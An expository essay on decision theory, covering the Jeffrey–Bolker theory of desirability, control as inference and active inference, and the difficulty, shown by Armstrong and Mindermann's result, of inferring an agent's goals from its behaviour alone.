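This freedom has limits. If nothing is better for the walker than 10 or worse than 0, then c must lie between about −0.18 and 0.22, and her probability of rain between about 0.33 and 0.82. Rescaling in Savage's model allowed almost any probability, but Jeffrey's framework excludes most of those rescalings because it includes comparisons that Savage's lacks. For example, our earlier rescaling, which made rain and no rain equally likely, made having the umbrella worth 6 in the rain and 4 in the dry. That misdescribes Jeffrey's walker, who is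 indifferent between learning that she has the umbrella in the rain and learning that she has it in the dry. Choices between Savage's acts never compare the two, because every act gives her something in both kinds of weather. However, nobody can offer her a choice of weather, so the extra comparisons are evidence about what news she would welcome, not what she would choose.

The zero of desirability is conventional in either framework, but it can still cause confusion. Jeffrey usually sets V(T) to 0, so that good news scores above zero and bad news below. On that scale, rain scores −2 for the walker. Orri Stefánsson has argued that once she learns that it will rain, its score must be 0, because something she already knows is no longer news, and that this contradicts Jeffrey's formula, which leaves the score at −2. Schwarz, in *A note on the scaling of desirability*, replies that both numbers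 are correct. The score of 0 takes her current outlook as the zero point, while −2 takes her earlier outlook, so the apparent contradiction comes from moving the zero partway through the argument.

### Getting a unique probability back

The range of probabilities narrows as the gap in desirability between the agent's best and worst prospects grows. If the walker's best prospect were 100 above the status quo and her worst 100 below, her probability of rain would have to be between 0.588 and 0.612. If desirability is unbounded in both directions, c has to be 0 and the probabilities are unique. Unboundedness in one direction is not enough. Broome points out that a suitable choice of the four numbers turns a scale that is unbounded in one direction into a bounded one, so a scale can be unbounded in that way without anything on it being extremely desirable.

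Broome and Joyce disagree about whether a rational agent's desirabilities could be unbounded both above and below. The usual objection is the St Petersburg game, in which a coin is tossed until it lands heads and the prize doubles with each toss, so that the expected prize is infinite. If utilities are unbounded, Savage's agent can always construct a gamble like this, but his theory doesn't allow infinite values. Broome replies that Jeffrey's agent can't attach prizes to coin tosses at will, so she need not consider such a gamble. Joyce still regards the game as a compelling reason to keep preferences bounded. Even Broome finds it unclear what distinguishes the preferences of an agent whose scale is unbounded in both directions, because Jeffrey's condition for this is hard to interpret.

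Joyce prefers to add information about belief directly. Besides her preferences, the agent has a *confidence ranking* that records which propositions she thinks are more likely than others. If this ranking obeys the usual axioms for comparative probability and fits her preferences in the right way, exactly one probability function represents both, and desirability is unique up to the choice of zero and unit.

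Very little extra information is needed once we know that a probability function represents her beliefs. Measure desirability from the status quo, so that V(T) = 0. If P and V fit her preferences and her actual probability for some proposition X is P*(X), then

c = [P*(X) − P(X)] / [P(X)V(X)]

as long as X is better or worse than the status quo. One number therefore fixes all the others. If the walker's real probability of rain is 0.48, then c = (0.48 − 0.6)/(0.6 × −2) = 0.1, which gives the second table. Learning only that she thinks rain exactly as likely as no rain would also be enough. In the state-dependent model of the previous section, by contrast, one such fact fixed nothing about the relative probabilities of the remaining states.

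Joyce has two reasons for accepting the extra information instead of returning to a theory like Savage's. The first is what other theories have to assume to get uniqueness. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, a chapter of Joyce's 1999 book, criticises a theory by Peter Fishburn that needs an act able to offset any difference between two events. In the chapter's example, one event is an asteroid destroying all life in the next five minutes and the other is a thousand years of peace and prosperity. No act could make a sane person indifferent between them.

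The second reason is that some beliefs don't seem to depend on preferences. If an agent could hold only the beliefs her preferences imply, the walker could have no view on whether rain was more likely than not, but she could acquire one by coming to care more about something unrelated. Joyce thinks this is absurd. A Buddhist who has extinguished all desire can still think some events unlikely. But if beliefs can go beyond what preferences imply, the preference axioms don't guarantee that beliefs are coherent. An agent with bounded preferences can obey all the axioms and still be more confident in X than in Y and more confident in not-X than in not-Y, which no probability function allows.

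In the discussion of *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann and colleagues mention another response, treating the range of probabilities as a kind of imprecise belief. This seems less attractive than Joyce's repair. People's beliefs often are imprecise, but the walker's opinion about rain has no reason to become even slightly more precise, let alone twenty times more, because she has discovered something wonderful to hope for and something terrible to fear. A commenter there suggests skipping the preference axioms and taking the averaging formula for desirability as an axiom, alongside the standard axioms of probability. That is also coherent. A representation theorem shows that preferences can stand in for beliefs and desires, but it doesn't show that preferences are more basic.

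### Probability and value as coordinates

Bolker's formulas are easier to understand as geometry. In 2009 Vladimir Nesov observed that an agent's preferences can be written as a ratio of two quantities that behave like probabilities. Scott Garrabrant turned this into a picture, which Abram Demski later wrote up. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with P as its horizontal coordinate and Q = PV as its vertical one, so desirability is the arrow's slope. If two propositions A and B are incompatible, the arrow for "A or B" is the sum of their arrows, because P and Q both add. This sum points in a direction between the two arrows, which is the averaging axiom.

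In these coordinates, Bolker's transformations become

P′ = dP + cQ

Q′ = bP + aQ

These are linear transformations of the plane. They can stretch, shear and rotate it, as long as they don't flip it over (ad − bc > 0) and every arrow still points to the right, which keeps its probability positive. These conditions preserve the order of the slopes. In this picture, choosing the axes means choosing which part of the preferences to treat as belief.

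Nesov's own version assumes that all utilities are positive and scales them to average 1. Q, the product of the probability P and the utility V, then obeys the laws of probability too, so one can use Q as the probability and −P/Q as the utility. An outcome with a probability of 0.1 and a utility of 5 becomes one with a probability of 0.5 and a utility of −0.2. The ranking is unchanged, because −P/Q equals −1/V, which increases whenever V does.

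In Demski's example, a traveller chooses between two paths. In Left World, the left path leads to a golden city (+1) and the right path to bandits (−1). In Right World, the right path leads to a pleasant village (+0.5) and the left to a swamp (−0.5). The traveller thinks the two worlds equally likely and doesn't yet know which path she will take, so each of the four combinations of world and path has a probability of 0.25. Going left averages 0.25 and going right averages −0.25.

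Now rotate every arrow anticlockwise by 30 degrees. A desirability of V becomes

V′ = (V cos 30° + sin 30°) / (cos 30° − V sin 30°)

and each probability is multiplied by cos 30° − V sin 30°. The results add up to about 0.87, so we divide them by that to get a total of 1 again:

| | Old probability | Old desirability | New probability | New desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left World, go left | 0.25 | 1 | 0.11 | 3.73 |
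| Left World, go right | 0.25 | −1 | 0.39 | −0.27 |
| Right World, go right | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.18 | 1.51 |
| Right World, go left | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.32 | 0.06 |

Going left now scores about 0.97 and going right about 0.29, so she still goes left. The difference between the paths has grown from 2 to 4 in Left World and from 1 to about 1.45 in Right World. The two worlds are still equally likely, but her choice is now evidence about which one she is in. If she goes left, there is a 75% chance that she is in Right World, and if she goes right, there is a 69% chance that she is in Left World. The rotated traveller expects to take the wrong path 71% of the time, but she makes up for it by caring far more about the golden city.

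Readers of Demski's account found this correlation baffling, since nothing about the paths could produce it. Demski agreed that it was strange but thought, correctly, that it followed from the axioms. Joyce's repair shows that we also need information about the traveller's beliefs that her preferences don't contain. If we know that she doesn't regard her choice as evidence about the world, only c = 0 fits, which rules out the rotation.

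Another objection is that any ranking can be written as a ratio, so there is no reason to call the denominator a probability. This goes too far, because the ranking constrains the denominator. Take three incompatible propositions, a, b and c, where the agent prefers a to b. If all three are equally likely, she must also prefer "a or c" to "b or c". But she might have the opposite preference because she gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 and desirabilities of 10, 8 and 0, so that "a or c" scores 2.5 and "b or c" scores 5.3. No choice of desirabilities would then let us describe her as thinking the three equally likely. These constraints show only that the denominator works as a set of weights, so the objection still seems right that we haven't shown the weights to be her beliefs.

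One reader preferred the approach of the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who derives the laws of probability from conditions on reasonable belief before introducing utility. Demski thinks it is cheating to use axioms that rule out the rotation, such as Savage's. But starting with belief is not cheating if we can learn about beliefs from something other than preferences. It gives us the confidence ranking that Joyce wants to add. Bolker's theorem is a problem only for those who hope to derive beliefs from preferences alone. Wei Dai has also asked why a mind should store the two separately, which this does not answer.

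### Preferences without complete worlds

Statisticians often treat utility as a function that assigns a number to every complete way the world could be. The desirability of an event is then an average over the worlds in which it happens. Jeffrey's agent can evaluate events directly, even if there are no complete worlds to average over. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues that this allows preferences that are difficult or impossible to compute under the usual approach.

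The view Demski opposes has three parts: worlds are roughly physical configurations of the universe, utility is a function of worlds, and a computer could calculate that function to any desired accuracy. On this view, someone who cares about beauty needs a utility function that measures beauty from a list of particle positions. The third part also excludes some simple preferences. Suppose an agent gets 10 if she ever presses a button and −10 if she never does. We can write a world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 on the day she presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program reading the string can report 10 once it finds a 1, but it can never report −10, because a 1 could still follow any finite number of zeros.

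An agent who evaluates events doesn't need to read the whole string. Suppose she initially gives a probability of 1/4 to pressing the button on day 1, 1/8 to day 2, 1/16 to day 3 and so on, which leaves 1/2 for never pressing it. After n days without a press, her probability that she will ever press it is 1/(1 + 2ⁿ), which falls from 1/2 at the start to 1/3 after one day and 1/9 after three. The desirability of her situation falls from 0 to about −3.3 after one day and −7.8 after three. She can calculate these values easily, and since pressing the button is worth 10, she presses it immediately.

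In a review published with the essay, Vanessa Kosoy shows that the example depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. If the button is instead pressed on day n when a randomly chosen computer program halts after n steps, the button can easily be simulated day by day, but no algorithm can compute the probability that it is ever pressed. An agent who evaluates events directly may therefore still be unable to calculate the probabilities she needs. Kosoy also doubts that we should want to accommodate such preferences. If waiting had some benefit, every delay would be an improvement but waiting forever would be the worst option, so there would be no best plan. A utility function also need not refer to particles, since it could apply to people and other large-scale things, with the agent learning physics later as extra detail.

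Demski replies that theorists should avoid ruling out coherent preferences that humans might have, and that an agent with no best plan can aim to limit its losses. Demski hopes to handle the harder cases with *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. But Demski accepts that an agent using this method could keep believing that it will eventually press the button without ever pressing it.

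Alex Mennen objects on psychological grounds in the same discussion. People seem to judge an action by considering what might happen, how likely it is and how good it would be, and Jeffrey's framework appears to leave this process out. This objection seems wrong, since the averaging formula describes exactly this process. But the framework doesn't specify a point at which the process has to end. Savage's agent eventually reaches consequences that need no further analysis, whereas Jeffrey's can stop wherever she has a good enough estimate and divide the event again if she later needs a better one.

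Demski has since conceded that the essay makes a case only against one particular view of utility functions, not against utility functions in general. A probability function and a utility function over worlds together determine probabilities and desirabilities for events, so Jeffrey's framework includes the usual one as a special case. It is less clear whether the usual framework also includes Jeffrey's. A modeller may be able to reconstruct worlds as infinitely detailed descriptions, but the utility function on those worlds might not be computable even if the desirability of every event is computable.

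### Merging agents who disagree

The framework also changes what happens when people with different beliefs try to act as a group. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that if a group and its members all have preferences that obey expected utility theory, and the group prefers whatever its members unanimously prefer, then the group's utility is a sum of its members' utilities. Harsanyi assumed that everyone accepts the same probabilities. In versions based on Savage's theory, people can start with different beliefs, but the theorem's conditions are consistent only if everyone assigns the same probability to every event.

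Broome finds that Bolker's axioms require much less agreement. Under mild assumptions, the members have to agree only about propositions that everyone finds exactly as good as the status quo. If desirability is measured from the status quo, the group's Q is still a weighted sum of its members' Qs. But Broome gives counterexamples showing that the group's desirabilities need not be a sum of the members' desirabilities. They are a sum exactly when some permitted choice of Bolker's four numbers for each person makes everyone's probabilities the same. So two people who are assigned different probabilities may still count as agreeing, because their preferences can also be represented with the same probabilities. To guarantee this, Broome has to assume that everyone's desirabilities are unbounded in both directions and that their preferences are largely independent.

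The picture of arrows suggests a simpler way to merge people, which is to add up their Ps as well as their Qs. This can override a unanimous preference. Suppose two business partners are comparing plans A and B:

| | Probability of A | Desirability of A | Probability of B | Desirability of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partner | 0.1 | 10 | 0.4 | 9 |
| Second partner | 0.4 | 2 | 0.1 | 1 |

Both partners prefer A, but adding their arrows gives A a desirability of (1 + 0.8)/0.5 = 3.6 and B a desirability of (3.6 + 0.1)/0.5 = 7.4, so the merged agent prefers B. This happens because the first partner is more enthusiastic about both plans and thinks B is much more likely than A, so that partner's enthusiasm counts mostly towards B. The reversal can't happen if the partners agree on how likely each plan is, even if they disagree about everything that would follow from each plan.

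## Can a preference be written as a probability?

Jeffrey's Q multiplies each proposition's desirability by its probability, so it depends on what the agent believes. Two research programmes turn utility into a probability distribution without using the agent's beliefs. *Control as inference* comes from reinforcement learning, and *active inference* from neuroscience, where Karl Friston and others developed it as a theory of how brains work. Both describe what the agent wants by giving better results higher probability, then look for actions that fit this description. If the approach works, a theory of agents might need only probabilities.

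### Matching a target

The simplest version gives each result x a target probability

p*(x) = exp(u(x)/β) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(u(x)/β) over all results, which makes the target probabilities add up to 1. The positive number β, the *temperature*, controls how strongly the target favours better results. A low temperature puts almost all the probability on the best result.

Now let p(x) be the probability of x if the agent performs a particular act. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far this prediction is from the target:

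D(p‖p*) = Σ p(x) ln[p(x)/p*(x)]

It is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. Since ln p*(x) = u(x)/β − ln Z, we can rewrite it as

D(p‖p*) = ln Z − (U + βH)/β

where U is the act's expected utility and H = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) is its *entropy*, a measure of how unpredictable the result is. Z is the same for every act, so the act with the smallest divergence is the one with the highest U + βH. An agent who follows this rule will give up some expected utility for a less predictable result.

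Suppose the walker has two routes home, and that arriving dry is worth 1 to her and arriving wet is worth 0:

| | Route A | Route B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arriving dry | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Expected utility | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Entropy | 0.325 | 0.611 |
| Divergence if β = 1 | 0.088 | 0.002 |
| Divergence if β = 0.1 | 0.675 | 2.389 |

With β = 1, the target is about 0.73 for dry and 0.27 for wet. Route B almost matches it, so the rule picks B even though A has the higher expected utility. With β = 0.1, the target for dry is above 0.9999 and the rule picks A. The choice changes from A to B as β rises past about 0.7.

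The result is even stranger for a route that is certain to keep her dry. With β = 1, its divergence is 0.313, so the rule ranks it below A, B and a route with only a 50% chance of keeping her dry (0.120).

### What the rewriting preserves

An agent can use the target and still maximise expected utility, so this bad advice does not come from the target itself. *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, a blog post by johnswentworth (2021), treats the target as a code. Morse code has a short signal for the common letter e and a long one for the rare letter q. The best code for p* also gives more probable results shorter descriptions, using −log₂ p*(x) bits for the result x. With β = 1, "dry" takes 0.45 bits and "wet" takes 1.89, so describing the walker's result takes 0.60 bits on average if she chooses A and 0.88 if she chooses B.

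These averages rank acts by expected utility at any temperature, because −ln p*(x) equals ln Z − u(x)/β. In the post's main example, the code assigns short descriptions to worlds that contain a house and longer ones to worlds that contain piles of lumber, so a builder who turns the lumber into a house shortens the description of the world.

The target preserves everything about the utility function that matters in Savage's theory. The odds it gives to two results determine the difference between their utilities, as a multiple of β. We lose only the utility function's zero and unit, which the modeller can choose freely under Savage's theorem anyway. However, with infinitely many results, Z may be infinite, and then there is no target.

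*Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (Rosas, Hyland and Polani, 2026) groups this rewriting with the Jeffrey–Bolker rotation, since both use the fact that expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities. But the rotation changes the agent's probabilities to compensate for a change in her utilities, whereas this rewriting keeps her predictions the same and changes only the form of her utilities.

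The average description length in bits is the entropy plus the divergence. Minimising only the divergence leaves out the entropy, which changes the agent's preferences. Multiplying every utility by 10 makes no difference in Savage's theory, but here it has the same effect as lowering β from 1 to 0.1, so it sends the walker home by a different route. No other utilities for dry and wet would explain her choices. The expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its prizes, but with β = 1 she prefers a 73% chance of staying dry to being certain of either outcome.

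Her choice also depends on how finely the modeller divides the results. Suppose she tosses a coin when she arrives dry, and the modeller lists "dry, heads" and "dry, tails" as separate results, each worth 1. The formula now gives the dry results a total of 0.84 instead of 0.73. The divergences become 0.013 for A and 0.066 for B, so adding the coin toss leads her to choose A, even though she doesn't care how the coin lands. In Jeffrey's theory, dividing a proposition this way is harmless. A modeller could avoid the problem by splitting the original 0.73 equally between heads and tails, but would have to decide beforehand which divisions should not matter.

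*Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization* uses this dependence to make the two rules agree. Suppose each result records whether route A would have kept the walker dry, whether route B would have, and whether she is dry. Her choice doesn't affect the weather on either route, so if the weather on one is independent of the weather on the other, the entropy is 0.936 whichever route she takes. With β = 1, the divergences are then 0.864 for A and 1.064 for B, so minimising divergence means choosing A. The same method works for other decisions. Minimising divergence can therefore reproduce expected utility, but only if the modeller describes the results so that the entropy stays fixed.

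### Control as inference

Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, gives the standard account of control as inference. It starts with an ordinary model of how actions change states, and adds a yes-or-no *optimality variable* O at each step. The probability of a yes depends on the reward r for taking action a in state s:

p(O = 1 | s, a) = exp(r(s, a))

A probability can't exceed 1, so no reward can be positive, but the modeller can always subtract the highest reward from every reward. We then suppose that the answer was yes at every step and infer which actions the agent took. The probability of any course of events is then proportional to its ordinary probability multiplied by the exponential of its total reward.

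Writing a preference as a probability is attractive mostly for practical reasons. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains, any method for approximate probabilistic inference then becomes a possible method for choosing actions. Working out an agent's rewards from its behaviour becomes another inference problem in the same model.

When chance affects the results, however, this inference can favour reckless gambles. Suppose a safe action has a reward of −1, while a gamble has an even chance of 0 or −10, which is much worse on average, at −5. The probability of a yes is exp(−1), or 0.37, for the safe action, and ½ × 1 + ½ × exp(−10), or 0.50, for the gamble. If the agent was equally likely to take either beforehand, then given a yes, there is a 58% chance that she gambled. If she did gamble, a yes also makes it almost certain that the gamble paid off, so the inference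 lets her preferences affect her beliefs about luck.

Levine fixes this by holding the chances in the world at their true values and letting only the agent's policy change. The agent then gambles about 2% of the time. She maximises expected reward plus the entropy of her *actions*. The entropy of the results drops out because the same chances appear in both the target distribution over whole courses of events and the predicted one, so they cancel. The walker therefore favours route A at every temperature β, taking it 55% of the time if β = 1, 88% if β = 0.1, and almost always as β approaches zero.

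*Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right* (2023) objects that this is not valid inference about which action is optimal. The objection seems right, because if the walker knows the odds on both routes, she should be certain that A is better. The 55% therefore can't be her degree of belief that A is better; it is how often the model has her choose A. The difference matters more when she doesn't know the odds, since agents built this way can do badly even in simple tasks that need sustained exploration.

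*The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) notes that control as inference doesn't need a desired distribution over results, and asks whether it is a good idea to express preferences as one. The walker's case supports this doubt, because a target of 0.73 for dry and 0.27 for wet records well how much she prefers being dry, but she doesn't want to be wet 27% of the time.

### Active inference and information

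Millidge, Seth and colleagues (2020), in *On the Relationship of Active Inference and Control as Inference*, find that active inference and control as inference differ mainly in where they encode preferences. Control as inference keeps an accurate model of the world and adds an optimality variable to it. Active inference biases the model's probabilities for future observations, without adding a variable, so that the model predicts what the agent would like to observe. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) describes active inference as encoding goals "through priors" and control as inference as encoding them "through conditioning".

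Modellers have some freedom in what they define preferences over, because they can usually translate rewards for states into preferences for observations, or the reverse. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (2022) describes active-inference agents with preferences over observations, over their own internal states, or over rewards that they treat as observations. According to *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (2025), researchers have paid little attention to how this choice affects behaviour.

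The two approaches also treat information differently. An active-inference agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*. If she can update her beliefs exactly, this is

G = −Σ p(o) ln p*(o) − I

where o is an observation and I is the *information gain*, which measures how much she expects the observation to change her beliefs about hidden facts. The first term is the average description length again, so minimising G amounts to maximising U + βI. The divergence rule had entropy in place of information gain. Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, show how the two are related. The entropy of an observation is its information gain plus the noise that would remain even if the agent knew all the hidden facts. An agent who minimises divergence therefore seeks information, but she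 also seeks noise.

Suppose the walker knows route A well, and her 10% risk of getting wet there comes from unpredictable showers. Route B is new to her. She thinks there is a 70% chance that trees shelter the whole path, in which case she will stay dry, and otherwise she will get wet. She would find out by walking B once, so B's information gain is 0.611, while A's is zero. With β = 1, A scores 0.9 and B scores 1.311, so she tries B. If the risk on B also came from unpredictable showers, she would learn nothing there and would take A.

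The divergence rule picks B in both cases. An agent using control as inference takes B 45% of the time in both, because she explores only by acting at random. Active inference does better here, since it distinguishes a path worth investigating from one that is merely unreliable. But it treats information as good in itself, so an active-inference walker would try B even on her last day in town. Someone who maximises expected utility would also try B if she had many more walks ahead of her, because she could use what she learned.

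Millidge, Seth and Buckley also suggest that minimising divergence could explain *probability matching*. When people choose repeatedly between an option that pays off 90% of the time and one that pays off 10% of the time, they often pick the worse one about 10% of the time, although they would earn more by always picking the better one. The explanation is only partly convincing. With utilities of 1 and 0 and β = 1, the agent would come closest to her target by picking the better option 79% of the time. To get 90%, we have to set β to about 0.66, and the theory gives no reason to choose that value.

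### One distribution or two?

Some supporters of active inference think it makes desires unnecessary. In a 2022 book, Thomas Parr, Giovanni Pezzulo and Friston state that the theory "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". *Born to Act*, a preprint on desire in active inference, argues that there is no need for a dichotomy between belief and desire. On this view, an agent expects to reach her destination and acts to make the expectation come true.

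Critics reply with the *dark room problem*. If an agent only tries to make her predictions come true, she could sit in a dark room, predict darkness and always be right. The usual answer is that some of her predictions are optimistic, for example that her stomach will be full. When she gets hungry, she has to leave the room and eat to make this prediction true.

Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum explain in *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds* why this answer is unsatisfactory. An optimistic prediction must resist evidence, or a hungry agent would conclude that she is a creature who goes hungry. But she must also be able to change it. The philosopher Colin Klein gives the example of someone who predicts that she will drink water when she is thirsty. She should drop the prediction if she learns that the water is contaminated, but not if she has only gone a long time without a drink. Ordinary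 belief updating could treat these cases differently only if the prediction came with an enormous list of exceptions. If her desires are separate from her beliefs, she can stop wanting the water and keep her other beliefs.

They argue that models based on expected free energy already contain such desires. These models store the agent's beliefs about her surroundings in two matrices, A and B, and her preferred observations in a third, C. Imagine an agent who prefers seeing red to blue but finds only blue wherever she goes. She updates A to expect blue, but C doesn't change, so she still prefers red. C guides her actions without following the evidence about her surroundings, as we would expect of a desire.

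The mathematics supports this reply. A divergence compares two distributions, here the agent's prediction for an act and her target. If she used her prediction for each act as the target too, every divergence would be zero and she would have no reason to choose one act over another. Calling the target a "prior belief" doesn't change this, because in this literature a belief can be any probability distribution. *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology* (Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer, 2022) similarly holds that the theory is compatible with everyday talk of desires, even though its equations have no term called "desire".

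Recent models also separate beliefs from preferences. *Spike-based Belief Propagation in Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) has no reward function, but its central equation includes one distribution that predicts each future observation and another that encodes which observations the agent prefers. *Active Inference* (2026), which proposes using these models to study agency in AI systems, represents beliefs as the agent's probabilities for hidden states and desires as its prior preferences. It traces unexpected behaviour to mistaken beliefs, unusual preferences or wrong assumptions in the model, which would be impossible if beliefs and preferences were the same thing.

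Evidence can, however, update the preference distribution as well as the belief distribution. Noor Sajid and colleagues have built agents that learn their preferences by counting what they observe. Junker and colleagues compare such an agent to a visitor to an Italian village who happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, concludes that she must like it, and eats it for the rest of her life. In the simulations, agents that met obstacles more often than their goal learned to seek out obstacles. Junker and colleagues conclude that preferences need their own learning rule, since people can tell after one bite that they dislike something.

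*On the Variational Costs of Changing Our Minds* (2025) models agents who have preferences about what they believe and incur a penalty for changing their minds. Their beliefs depend partly on what they would like to be true, but the model still represents beliefs and preferences separately.

A better test is to ask what would count as a mistake. If the walker predicts that she will stay dry on route B and gets soaked, her prediction was mistaken and she should revise it, but she has no reason to change her preference for being dry.

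To apply this test to a real system, we need a way to identify its target. *Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (2020) points out that we can describe any system that has settled into a stable pattern as minimising divergence if we take what it actually does as the target. A stone at the bottom of a hill would then match its target perfectly. The target explains a system's behaviour only if we have some reason for choosing it besides the behaviour itself.

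## Can behaviour show what an agent's goal is and how well it pursues it?

If a woman keeps missing her bus, she may not care about catching it, or she may care and be bad at getting up. Savage's and Jeffrey's theories cannot represent this difference, because they describe agents who always do what best serves their preferences. Real agents have biases and make mistakes, so a model of them needs both a goal and an account of how well they pursue it, and an observer has to work out both from the same behaviour.

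### Rewards that fit any behaviour

In *inverse reinforcement learning*, the researcher starts with a policy and looks for a reward that the policy would maximise, which reverses the usual problem of reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. One of them is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal because they all earn the same amount. Russell had discussed this result in 1998.

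Early methods avoided the zero reward by choosing the reward under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by the widest margin. Behaviour still doesn't determine the zero and unit of the reward scale, which is as harmless as it was for Savage's utilities. A single environment may also give the agent few chances to reveal what she wants, but Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh showed in 2016 that an observer can overcome this by watching her act optimally in enough different environments.

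All of this assumes that she acts optimally. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption and find an ambiguity that further observation cannot remove.

### One morning, five explanations

One formal model splits an agent into a reward R and a *planner* p, a function that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skills, biases and mistakes. A planner and a reward explain a policy π if p(R) = π.

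Consider a commuter who does three things. She sets her alarm at night, presses the snooze button in the morning, and then runs for the bus. If she had got up at once, she could have walked and been sure of catching it. After snoozing, she has a 70% chance of catching it if she runs and a 20% chance if she walks. Without the alarm, she would have missed it. Here are five explanations:

| Explanation | Reward | Planner |
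|---|---|---|
| Weak will | Bus 10, snooze 2, running −1 | Maximises the total, but triples any reward or cost that comes immediately |
| Love of sleep | Bus 10, snooze 6, running −1 | Maximises the expected total |
| Perversity | Bus −10, snooze −6, running 1 | Minimises the expected total |
| Habit | 0 for everything | Sets the alarm, snoozes and runs, whatever the reward |
| Each act for its own sake | 1 for setting the alarm, 1 for snoozing, 1 for running | Takes the highest immediate reward |

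If she has a weak will, getting up is worth 10 to her, and snoozing and then running is worth 2 + 0.7 × 10 − 1 = 8. She ought to get up, but her bias triples the immediate pleasure and makes snoozing seem worth 12. If she loves sleep, snoozing really is worth 12, and she makes no mistake. A bias that triples a reward of 2 has the same effect that morning as an unbiased taste worth 6.

The perverse commuter has the sleep-lover's rewards with the signs reversed, and she chooses the plan with the lowest total, −12. Minimising −R is the same as maximising R, so a perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R act the same way in every situation.

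Habit can explain any policy, and it works equally well if we replace the zero reward with any other. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward. Watching the agent for longer can't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Asking her can't help by itself either. If she says she wishes she had got up, that is one more action for a planner to produce, and we need a further assumption to treat it as sincere.

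A flatmate who only wants to predict whether the commuter will run tomorrow can ignore all five explanations and use the policy. A model therefore doesn't need to distinguish goal from competence if it only has to predict behaviour that the policy already covers. The distinction matters if the flatmate wants to help. Disabling the snooze button would make a weak-willed commuter better off by 2 and a sleep-lover worse off by 2, and a perverse commuter would want to miss the bus. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that, whatever a helper does, some reward that fits the behaviour makes the resulting loss at least half the largest loss possible.

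### Why simplicity does not settle it

Scientists often have several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. They then argue in four steps that this preference does not pick out the sensible explanation:

1. Running a planner on a reward gives the policy, so any explanation of the policy already contains it. No explanation can be much simpler than the policy itself.
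2. The habit explanation is the policy plus a short instruction to ignore the reward. Rewarding each act for its own sake also adds only a few lines. Both are therefore close to the minimum.
3. Reversing the signs in both the planner and the reward also takes only a few lines, so every explanation has a perverse twin of about the same complexity.
4. A sensible explanation needs information that the policy does not contain, because it has to state which parts of the behaviour are biases and how strong each bias is. It is therefore probably more complex than the habit explanation.

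The first three steps hold for any programming language that can express these operations briefly. The fourth is a conjecture. The argument for it is that an account of bias needs a lot of detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about what is rational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them.

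The fourth step is open to doubt. If the commuter's brain contains something like a planner and a reward, the shortest program for her behaviour might work by running them, and the habit explanation would then be a few lines longer. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves an explanation's probability, so the planner explanation would be about a million times as probable if it were only 20 bits shorter. But changing the programming language can easily add or remove 20 bits, so this is an unreliable way to decide what someone wants.

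Other measures of complexity don't help much. If a program's running time counts as well as its length, the habit explanation is still close to the simplest. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complex would exclude it, but an explanation could meet that requirement by treating behaviour as habit in half the situations and as done for its own sake in the rest.

### Assumptions, priors and interventions

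Researchers must therefore assume something about how people choose. A common assumption is *noisy rationality*, under which people are more likely to choose better options and their mistakes are random. This rules out perversity, but it handles weak will badly. Random mistakes would not make the commuter snooze every morning, so a researcher who assumes them will conclude she loves sleep, and will become more confident with each morning they observe.

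Another approach uses prior knowledge about minds. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the label. If we know he hates anchovies, a mistake is the better explanation. De Font-Reaulx adds that we can infer some values from others. Someone who wants to avoid the flu, and believes a vaccine prevents it, probably wants the vaccine. This also lets us predict how people would feel about things they have never encountered, such as a scorpion in the bedroom.

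Inferences from behaviour about an agent's goal and how well it pursues it are often good, but they start from assumptions that can't come from behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann observe that people often agree about who is being irrational, and conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation.

Changing the agent's situation can also distinguish between explanations. Suppose the flatmate offers, the night before, to disable the snooze button. The pleasure of snoozing is no longer immediate, so a weak-willed commuter should accept, preferring 10 to 8. A sleep-lover should refuse, preferring 12 to 10. The offer is a good test between these two explanations, but it can't rule out perversity or habit, because we can find a planner to match either answer.

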